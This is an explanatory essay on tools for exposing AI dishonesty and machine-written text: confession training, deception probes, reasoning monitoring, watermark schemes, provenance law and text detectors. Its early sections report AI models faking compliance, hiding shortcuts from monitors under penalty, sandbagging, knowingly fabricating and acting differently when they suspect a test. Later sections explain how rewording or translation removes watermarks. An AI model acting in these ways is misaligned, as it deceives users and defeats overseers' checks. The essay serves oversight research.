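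The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a case where a model had to meet exact counts in its sentences. The model added numbers such as "(12)" to make it look as if it had counted, but the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it admitted it had not met the counts.

In tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke a rule and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure combines two events, so it understates how often the model fails to confess once it has broken a rule. If the model broke a rule in a quarter of the cases, it failed to confess to about 18% of its violations (4.4 divided by 25). The figure also doesn't show how often the model confessed to something it hadn't done, which matters if a person has to investigate every confession.

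When the model was trained with a grader that was easy to fool, its answers became better at tricking the grader while its confessions became more accurate, The Decoder reports. Rewarding confessions separately from answers can therefore keep the confessions honest even when training makes the answers less honest. However, confession training made the confessions only modestly more honest, because even before that training the model admitted to much of its bad behaviour when asked.

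A confession doesn't correct the answer, and it can reveal only what the model can recognise. If a model has learned a wrong date and has no information to the contrary, its confession won't reveal the error. A company could use confessions to choose which answers to hold back for checking, but it would still need another method for such errors.

### Probes for lying

A lie detector that reads the model's activations wouldn't need the model to cooperate. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using contrasting pairs of examples, one with instructions to be honest and the other with instructions to be deceptive. They then tested whether the probes also worked in more realistic situations, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a safety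 test.

When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. This is a strong result, but false alarms would still outnumber correct flags where deception is rare. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers are deceptive. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct. The researchers concluded that the probes were not yet a robust defence.

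It is also unclear what such a probe detects. In the training pairs, the deceptive condition comes with an instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to recognise the instruction, or a topic such as fraud, rather than lying. It would then do well on tests that resemble its training examples but miss a lie told in an ordinary conversation. It might also flag a truthful answer about fraud.

To distinguish these explanations, testers need many kinds of lies, matched with honest answers in similar settings. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collects lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. The existing detectors it tested consistently missed certain kinds, especially where the conversation alone didn't show whether the model was lying. A company would most need a probe in these cases, because a reader has no other way to notice the lie.

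The same contrast between honest and deceptive instructions can be used to change a model as well as monitor it. Ren and colleagues compared the activations of two older open models under the two kinds of instruction, then trained small additions to the models that moved their activations towards the honest pattern. This raised honesty on MASK by 6.6 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 13.1 for Llama-2-13B. Adding an instruction to be honest instead raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points respectively. Neither method eliminated lying, and on the smaller model the instruction worked better than the training.

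Anthropic uses a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which describes the model's activations at a given point in words. An AI investigator compares these descriptions with what the model wrote. For Mythos 5.1, the investigator found cases where the model made something up while its activations represented the material as fabricated, and others where the model left out a caveat that its activations represented as important. The descriptions can be wrong, and the investigator mostly read transcripts that monitoring had already flagged in an early version of the model. The findings are therefore evidence that knowing fabrication occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

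### What written reasoning can show

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal deception that isn't evident from the answer alone. For example, the MASK result for the moon landing claim is easier to interpret because Mythos 5.1 wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false. But this evidence is useful only if training doesn't reward the model for omitting such statements from its reasoning.

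In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that mistakenly applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model openly discussed fewer shortcuts under the penalty, but this didn't mean that it took fewer. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed ones would have concluded that the penalty was working well. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Confession training keeps its rewards separate for a similar reason.

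OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their recent models have more control over what they write in their reasoning, so that reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for monitoring.

Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos 5.2 by examining internal activity during its automated audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test in a way that appeared to influence a substantive choice, up from 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

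A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more honestly than it would with real users. It may also agree to a false or harmful request because it thinks the situation is fake and nobody will be hurt, and Anthropic found examples of Mythos 5.1 knowingly failing tests in this way. Until developers measure how much this suspicion changes behaviour, and in which direction, they can't correct an honesty score for it.

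## Marking machine-written text with a watermark

A watermark is evidence of where a text came from, which is useful even though it doesn't show whether the text is true. A newspaper that receives a supposed eyewitness account will treat it differently if a model wrote it, and an investigator may be able to connect hundreds of false product reviews to a single model. Developers can also keep marked text out of their training data, so that new models don't learn the mistakes of old ones. Google Translate probably used a mark for this purpose as early as 2011, according to Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*

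### The green list

The main schemes act when the model picks its next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". Normally an arbitrary random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine it. Anyone with the key can later check whether the words match the choices the key would produce.

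*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) marks text using a "green list" of tokens. Before each token, the software combines a key with the preceding text to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into green and red tokens. The split changes with the preceding text. In the strict version, the model can choose only green tokens.

The strict rule can force a model to write something false. In another of Anthropic's examples, a model is naming Isaac Newton's most famous work and has written "Principia". The only correct next word is "Mathematica", but if half the vocabulary is green, the rule forbids that word half the time.

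The softer version adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token before the software turns the scores into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and each started with a 50% chance, the chance of "overcast" rises to 88%. But if "Mathematica" started at 99.9% and is red while every alternative is green, it still has a 99.3% chance. The softer rule therefore does little harm to the text where only one word fits, but such words also provide almost no evidence of the watermark.

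To test a text, the holder of the key works out the lists again and counts the green tokens. If G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens and g is the green share of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count under chance. The table applies the formula with g = 0.5.

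| Text tested | Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z | Chance of so many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.2 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| One short post | 25 | 16 | 12.5 | 1.4 | About 1 in 9 |
| 100 such posts together | 2,500 | 1,600 | 1,250 | 14 | Negligible |

The article and the short post have almost the same share of green tokens, but the post's z-score is too low to show that it was watermarked, because z grows with the square root of the length. Testing many posts together can provide enough evidence, so a watermark could help trace a campaign of short false messages. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that this works only if the texts are sufficiently independent and the test allows for duplicates, since copies of a post add no evidence.

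### Keyed random numbers

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different method in 2022 that leaves the model's probabilities alone. For every candidate token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to compute a number u between 0 and 1 that looks random. It then picks the token with the highest value of

u^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave the token. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and u = 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and u = 0.7. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the software writes "grey". In another context the numbers would differ, and across all possible values of u, "overcast" wins exactly 60% of the time.

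The winning token tends to have a high u, so the detector computes −ln(1 − u) for each token in the text and adds up the results. The average is 1 per token in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

Under this method, the software always makes the same choice when the key and the preceding text are the same, so a user who asks for a second version of an answer may get the first one again. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called TextSeal that restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

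OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, addresses the same problem by combining the green list's randomness with Aaronson's method. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), the scheme limits how much of the model's freedom of choice the mark can use, and the extra variety makes the mark harder to detect.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate it with three rounds:

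1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed. For each round, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1.
2. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value for that round goes through, and a random choice breaks ties.
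4. The four winners meet in the second round and the last two in the third, each time with new values. The final winner becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Literally running that many would require more than a billion candidates, so the software can calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities instead. To detect the mark, the software recalculates the values and averages them over all tokens and rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

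A scheme can favour certain words and still leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average, as a single round shows. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance, and the software draws two candidates.

| Value of "overcast" | Value of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the second row, "overcast" is chosen unless both candidates are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time. The four cases are equally likely, so the chance of "overcast" averages 50%, the same as without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues call a scheme with this property non-distortionary. The watermark changes individual choices, but a reader without the key sees each word as often as before.

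A stricter version of this property covers complete responses. If the same four tokens recurred in a response, the mark would push the model towards the same next word each time, which can make the text repetitive. SynthID-Text therefore applies the mark only the first time a four-token sequence occurs in a response. On average over keys, any complete response is then as likely as it would be without the mark. Several responses to one question can still be more alike than they would be without it. A developer can choose a stronger mark by matching more than two candidates at a time, but this distorts the probabilities.

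### Whether readers notice a difference

Google tested the watermark on users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

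This is strong evidence that users don't find marked answers worse, but weaker evidence about the answers' accuracy, because users often can't recognise an error. In a smaller test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on any of five qualities, including correctness. Marking also took little extra time, slowing a small model by 0.57% with 30 rounds.

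*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) independently tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. On prose, adding the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed of an unmarked response. On programming problems, Gemma-2-9B passed the tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, a small drop that probably isn't due to chance alone.

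Programmers were among the loudest critics when Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. These results suggest their fears about broken code were mostly exaggerated, but don't settle whether the watermark harms Claude's code, because nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude's output with and without it.

### How much marked text a detector finds

A detector can miss a watermark even if nobody has altered the text. Nemecek and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of unmarked responses. It caught 39% of marked prose passages that were 200 tokens long and 56–59% of those that were 400. On code it did little better than chance. A model writing code often has no choice about the next token, and between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Many of the code samples were also short.

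OpenAI's own figures for textGrain are higher. Its detector identifies about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The two results come from different models, texts and detectors, so they don't show which scheme is better. When someone changes a quarter of the words, the detection rate for OpenAI's watermark falls to 17%.

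A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose half of a set of 200-token passages carry the SynthID-Text watermark, and the detector finds 39% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 38% of the passages it doesn't flag will be watermarked.

### False alarms

The estimate of one false alarm in 100,000 for the 200-token article assumes that each token in unmarked text has an independent 50% chance of being green. Repeated phrases break this assumption. If a writer uses "on the other hand" six times, its tokens get the same colors each time. Detectors can reduce the problem by scoring each distinct sequence only once, but common phrases may still happen to be mostly green under a particular key. Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried 50 keys on unmarked text, picked one that behaved as the theory predicts, and checked it on 1.5 million Wikipedia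 documents.

Dao and colleagues found that this problem affects the schemes now in commercial use. Many published guarantees hold only on average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flagged human writing and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average false positive rate would be 1%. A provider that drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag human writing at ten times that rate.

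They tested 1,000 keys for each scheme at an advertised false-positive rate of 1%. For their reconstruction of OpenAI's textGrain detector, the average rate stayed near 1%, but some keys went well above it. The version of SynthID-Text that they believe companies use sets its threshold from a sample of unmarked text, so the threshold may be wrong for other kinds of text. On Python code, every key exceeded the intended rate.

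Dao and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence when a scheme guarantees an average false positive rate across keys. A provider that wants at most 1% false alarms can allow a 0.5% chance of having drawn a bad key and a 0.5% false positive rate with a good one. The detector then flags a text only if its score would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 times (0.005 × 0.005). If the false positive rate averages one in 40,000 across keys, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%. The detector would still flag the article with 130 green tokens. The remedy doesn't work for a detector that takes its threshold from a sample, since new kinds of text can change even its average false positive rate.

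As with probes for lying, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when marked text is rare. In an example from Phan and colleagues, 0.1% of documents carry the mark, and the detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so only 47.4% of the flagged documents are marked. A platform might accept that error rate when choosing which documents to examine further, but a university should not accuse a student on such evidence.

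Checking a text for many watermarks raises the risk of a false positive. If a checker tried 100 independent keys, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, an unmarked text would have a 9.5% chance of matching at least one.

### What a detected mark leaves open

Even a correct detection shows only that a model processed the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, so marked text can contain someone else's ideas and facts. A reporter who writes an accurate article in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will publish marked text, because Claude chose every English word. If the reporter only asks Claude to correct the grammar, it may change too few words for a detector to find the mark.

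When another model or a person rewords or translates a marked text, new words replace the ones that carried the watermark. Light editing usually leaves enough of the mark to detect in a long passage, but a full rewrite or a translation generally removes it. Chatbot answers often go through several such steps before publication, and Phan and colleagues note that most tests examine only one step at a time.

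A forged watermark is more dangerous than a missing one because it can make human-written text appear to come from a model. Someone could forge one to discredit a genuine document or to make it look as if a company's chatbot had produced a defamatory statement. A watermark is therefore weaker evidence than a digital signature, and a serious accusation needs support from other records.

Watermarking largely fails to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their users can leave the mark out. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult. Anyone who wants unmarked text can use one of them.

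Companies that watermark their text each use their own key, and there is no shared detector. Anthropic's key can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT or Gemini wrote a passage. A fact-checker with an unattributed article would have to ask every provider, and even if none of them found a watermark, the article could still have come from a model that doesn't watermark its text.

Separate keys also raise a privacy question, because a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text to its source by checking which key matches. Anthropic states that its mark can't be traced to a person, organisation or conversation. The published SynthID-Text method is consistent with that, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can distinguish one shared key from separate customer keys. Confirming Anthropic's statement would require an audit of how it manages its keys.

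### Whether a mark has to withstand every attack

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proved that no watermark can both preserve a text's quality and be impossible to remove. The proof assumes an attacker who can tell whether a text is still good and can generate alternative versions of it. Someone with access to another capable model could plausibly do both. There is also demand for removal tools. One that claimed to remove Claude's mark collected more than ten thousand stars (a kind of bookmark) on the software site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

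Defenders of watermarks reply that a mark still catches unaltered and careless use. Many people who copy text from a chatbot aren't trying to hide it, and the theorem concerns only what a determined attacker can do. This reply is convincing for filtering training data, since website owners have little reason to disguise ordinary machine-written pages. It is much less convincing for deliberate disinformation, because the people responsible have the strongest motive to remove the mark or use a model without one, and the watermark would help investigators only when someone was careless.

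Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept that a mark can't survive every attack and propose requirements that a provider could still meet, including a certificate before release, signed reports from the detector and regular recalibration once the system is in use. Under such rules, a person accused on the basis of a mark would at least know how the detector performs and when someone last checked it.

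### Who marks text today

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced in May that the company was bringing its text watermark to key Google products. By October, Dathathri and colleagues reported that Google was using it to mark responses in Gemini and Gemini Advanced.

Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of the same method. On its support page, it promises that every Claude model launched on or after August 2, 2026 will mark its text from the first day, in all Claude products and in every country. Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models, and by early December the page listed 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

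OpenAI was slower to act, although it had developed a text watermark years earlier. It held the watermark back partly because user feedback suggested that people would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text, according to *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025). In early September 2026, OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* still listed watermarks only for images and audio.

On October 5, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* set out a gradual introduction of text watermarking, which it described as an early technology with significant limitations. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI planned to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let developers elsewhere opt in through its API. In November, Dao and colleagues wrote that the opt-in was available and that the watermark was coming to Codex in the EU. A ChatGPT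 answer for a user in Brazil may therefore carry no watermark, while a Claude answer for the same user should carry one.

Most people can't yet check text for Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermark. Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview, to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that need it to comply with the law. OpenAI is offering access to researchers first.

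In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key by looking for unusual patterns in its word choices. The first ten attempts found nothing. A redesigned test found a pattern in a marked model but not in two unmarked ones. After Anthropic added those two to the list of marked models, one showed a similar pattern, but the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, still showed none. An open model without a watermark also produced a pattern of similar size. The results favour Anthropic's account, but the main test was formally inconclusive, and only the company's detector could confirm that a particular response carries the watermark.

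### What the law requires of text

A company that marks its text bears a cost that competitors can avoid, and it may lose users who dislike the mark. The European Union's AI Act reduces this disadvantage by requiring all providers on the EU market to mark their output. Article 50(2), as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, covers synthetic text, images, audio and video, and requires outputs to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".

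The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission published its guidelines less than two weeks earlier, on July 20, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Systems already on the market received more time, and the marketing blog Switas gives their deadline as December 2, 2026. This transition period explains why Anthropic spent the autumn adding marks to older models.

Delbianco and colleagues point out that the law qualifies the duty to mark text by technical feasibility, cost, the limits of each type of content and the state of the art. A provider may therefore be able to justify weak detection on short answers or code. Nemecek and colleagues object that no provider discloses whether it switches the mark off for predictable text, so outsiders can't tell how much of the output is covered.

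A voluntary code of practice accepts watermarking as one way to mark text and commits signatories to providing a means of detection. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Signing is a promise to comply, so it doesn't show that a company already marks its text.

Article 50 also requires some visible disclosures. According to Silicon Canals, professional users must label deepfakes, and they must label text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it. The rule on text comes closer to protecting truth than the watermark, because it gives publishers a reason to have someone read the text first. But a reviewer can miss an error, and the published article then needs no visible label.

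China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. They require services such as chatbots to show a visible notice with generated text and to put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. When someone copies text from a file into an email, the metadata label is lost, but a watermark remains because it is in the words themselves.

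California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but the state legislature postponed it to August 2, 2026, the same day as the European rules. It requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and to mark the images, video and audio that their systems generate. These requirements do not cover text, so a company could comply and still leave its chatbot's written answers unmarked.

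## Recognising machine-written text that carries no mark

When a text carries no watermark, or nobody with the watermark's key will check it, a detector can use only the wording. Some detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model, and others learn from examples to distinguish human writing from machine writing.

### How predictable a text is

A language model favours words to which it gives a high probability, and other language models usually give its text a high probability too. Perplexity, which measures this, is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that come next. The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

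This rule misclassifies some human text and some machine text. A person who uses common words and simple sentences produces text with low perplexity, and a model answering a strange request can produce text with high perplexity.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, looked instead at what happens when the wording changes slightly. Their method has one model make small rewrites of the text, then uses another to calculate

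log p(original) − average log p(rewrites)

where p is the probability the model gives to a whole passage. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak, so almost any change makes it less probable and the difference is positive. Changes to human text raise the probability about as often as they lower it, so the difference is close to zero. The original method needs many rewrites and the probabilities of the model suspected of writing the text, which companies often don't disclose. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) made the method cheaper by examining the probability of each token instead of scoring whole rewrites.

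*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduced Binoculars, a detection method that addresses the problem of strange requests. It divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under a second model on the same text. An odd subject raises both figures, so the ratio changes little. Human word choices are usually less probable under a model than another model's choices would be, so human text has a higher ratio. Binoculars needs two open models, but no access to the one that wrote the text.

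Detectors that measure how predictable a text is can fail when the older, smaller models they use no longer predict a new model's choices well. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested two such detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on passages that five leading models had written for mathematical papers. On text extracted from PDFs, with thresholds that flagged 0.1% of human passages, both detectors caught fewer than 1% of the machine passages.

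### Learning from examples

A classifier learns from texts labelled as human or machine-written. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) started with abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. They had a language model reduce each abstract to its key points and write a new abstract from them. They then trained RoBERTa, a small open language model, to distinguish 3,164 originals from their rewrites. Because both versions cover the same research, the classifier has to learn from the wording rather than the subject. They set the threshold for flagging a text as machine-written at the score that only 1% of about 31,000 other human abstracts exceeded.

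A classifier needs human text that predates chatbots, machine text of the same kind, and fresh examples whenever a new model writes differently. The commercial detector Pangram is a classifier. Its competitor GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across the text, according to Epoch AI.

General-purpose models can now recognise machine-written text when simply asked who wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), accuracy at this task rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, a dedicated detector.

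### What independent tests found

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on matching passages from four models. They chose a threshold for each detector in each genre using the same passages they then scored, which favours the detectors. Epoch AI used the detectors' default settings on 495 passages by 99 authors and on text from three models. The models wrote once from a short prompt and once in a particular author's style, after seeing five samples.

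The table compares these results with those from the three 2026 studies. The ranges cover different genres or models.

| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, six genres | Pangram | 0–0.8% | 98–100% |
| | GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 93–100% |
| | Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 95–100% |
| | RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 31–78% | 49–99% |
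| Epoch AI, short prompt | Pangram / GPTZero / Originality.ai | 0% / 0% / 4% | 100% / 99% / over 99% |
| Epoch AI, imitated style | Pangram / GPTZero / Originality.ai | Same human texts | 90% / 89% / 82% |
| Desai and colleagues, mixed texts | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 20–94% |
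| Huang and colleagues, mathematical proofs | Pangram 4 | 1 of 3,000 | 32% |

The best commercial detectors seldom flag human text in any of these tests, and they catch nearly all ordinary prose that a model wrote from scratch. They miss more when a model imitates an author, especially in science, where Epoch AI found that all three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitations.

Mathematical proofs are harder still, partly because extracting text from a PDF damages the formulas. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a detector, SnapJudge, to read images of the page. It detected 92% of machine-written proofs with a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they trained a smaller version without one model's proofs and tested it on those proofs, the detection rate fell by about seven percentage points on average.

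One of the twelve people who wrote the Desai study works for Pangram's maker, but the university tests also found very few false positives. It is harder to tell whether these rates hold for new writing, because testers can be sure of human authorship only for older texts. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, compared with 0.01% of the trusted texts. A machine may have written some of those articles, but no one can check.

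### When a new model arrives

Nakajima and Mizuno measured how quickly a classifier goes out of date, using 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. A classifier trained on rewrites by the version it was judging typically detected 99.9% of them. An institution has no examples of a new model's text at first, but classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier versions still detected at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 versions. For the other two, they detected 26.6% (GPT-5) and 3.8% (Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta).

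These two versions differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. An institution could therefore decide whether to retest its detector by comparing word frequencies in a sample of a new model's text with those in its predecessor's. Retesting on a fixed schedule is a poor alternative, because detection held up through many releases and then collapsed at one.

Training classifiers only on the newest models isn't enough, because people still use older ones. Classifiers trained on the GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Running all 23 classifiers side by side caught nearly everything but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each classifier added its own false alarms. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

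Pangram's weak points were different. It missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram's maker retired the tested version at the end of September 2026, so these figures may not apply to its successor, which would need a new test on current models before anyone relied on it.

### Writers working in a second language

Concern that detectors mistake non-native writers' work for machine text dates from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning their words were easy to predict. A writer with a limited vocabulary uses common words, which made these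 detectors more likely to flag the essay as machine-written.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran a much larger test, using manuscripts by non-native writers before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from before 2023, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple measure of word probability. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. Since the writers and content stayed the same, these detectors were responding partly to style. Park and colleagues used one fixed threshold for all 13, which probably exaggerates the differences, and did not test commercial detectors.

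Not every detector therefore has this bias, but there is less evidence about the commercial ones. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero and two other detectors on research abstracts and found that their errors disproportionately affected non-native authors.

Detectors can also flag writers who used AI only in permitted ways. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts that had received only light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. As with watermarks, a flag can be correct even if the writer broke no rule, and non-native writers have more reason to seek this kind of help.

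### What a flag proves about one person

As with watermarks, a detector's flags become less reliable when machine text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table shows the results for two sets of 10,000 texts.

| | 10% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Human texts flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
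| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |
| Share of all texts flagged | 9.9% | 1.9% |

In the second set, a flagged writer is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Even in the first, a university that punished every flagged writer would punish 90 innocent people. A new model makes this worse. If the detection rate fell to 3.8%, as it did with Muse-Glimmer, the first set would produce 38 correct flags and still 90 wrong ones, so only 30% of flags would be right.

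A lower false positive rate makes flags much more reliable. At one in 5,000, the rate Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, about 98% of the flags in the second set would be right. In 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen its position papers and rejected 178 without review, 18.4% of the submissions to that track. If the one-in-5,000 rate applied to that track, there would probably be no false flags, whereas a 1% rate would produce about eight. The lower rate comes from abstracts in one journal, though, and an accused author may write quite differently.

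The risk of a false positive also depends on which of a detector's labels the user counts as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT. The false positive rate was very low when only a confident "AI" label counted, but rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident labels counted too.

An accusation therefore needs evidence beyond a detector's score, such as drafts, notes or an interview about the work. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) describes a case in which the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld a student's complaint. The university had never considered whether its detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. In October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put their winning story under review after a journalist reported that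 a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI.

### Whether better models will become undetectable

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection has a mathematical limit. Their bound uses the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 if human and machine texts follow the same distribution and 1 if no text could come from both. For any detector, the probability of giving a random machine text a higher score than a random human one is at most

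1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.9, a detector's area under the ROC curve can be at most 99.5%. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 59.5%, not much better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that TV fell as models became more advanced, and concluded that detection would become harder.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that small differences add up. If a detector can examine several independent samples from the same source, the TV between human and machine sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. Suppose 60% of a model's sentences and 50% of human sentences have some feature. A detector can learn almost nothing from one sentence, since the TV is 0.1. With 100 independent sentences, a detector that flags a text when more than 55% have the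 feature errs about 16% of the time. The error rate falls to about 2% with 400 sentences and to less than 0.1% with 1,000.

The two results are compatible, because the first limits what a detector can learn from one observation and the second increases the number of observations. The second result depends on some difference remaining between human and machine writing, since no number of samples would help if a model matched human writing exactly. It also depends on samples that add new information. Sentences in one essay are not independent, and *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a longer text doesn't guarantee that the error will approach zero.

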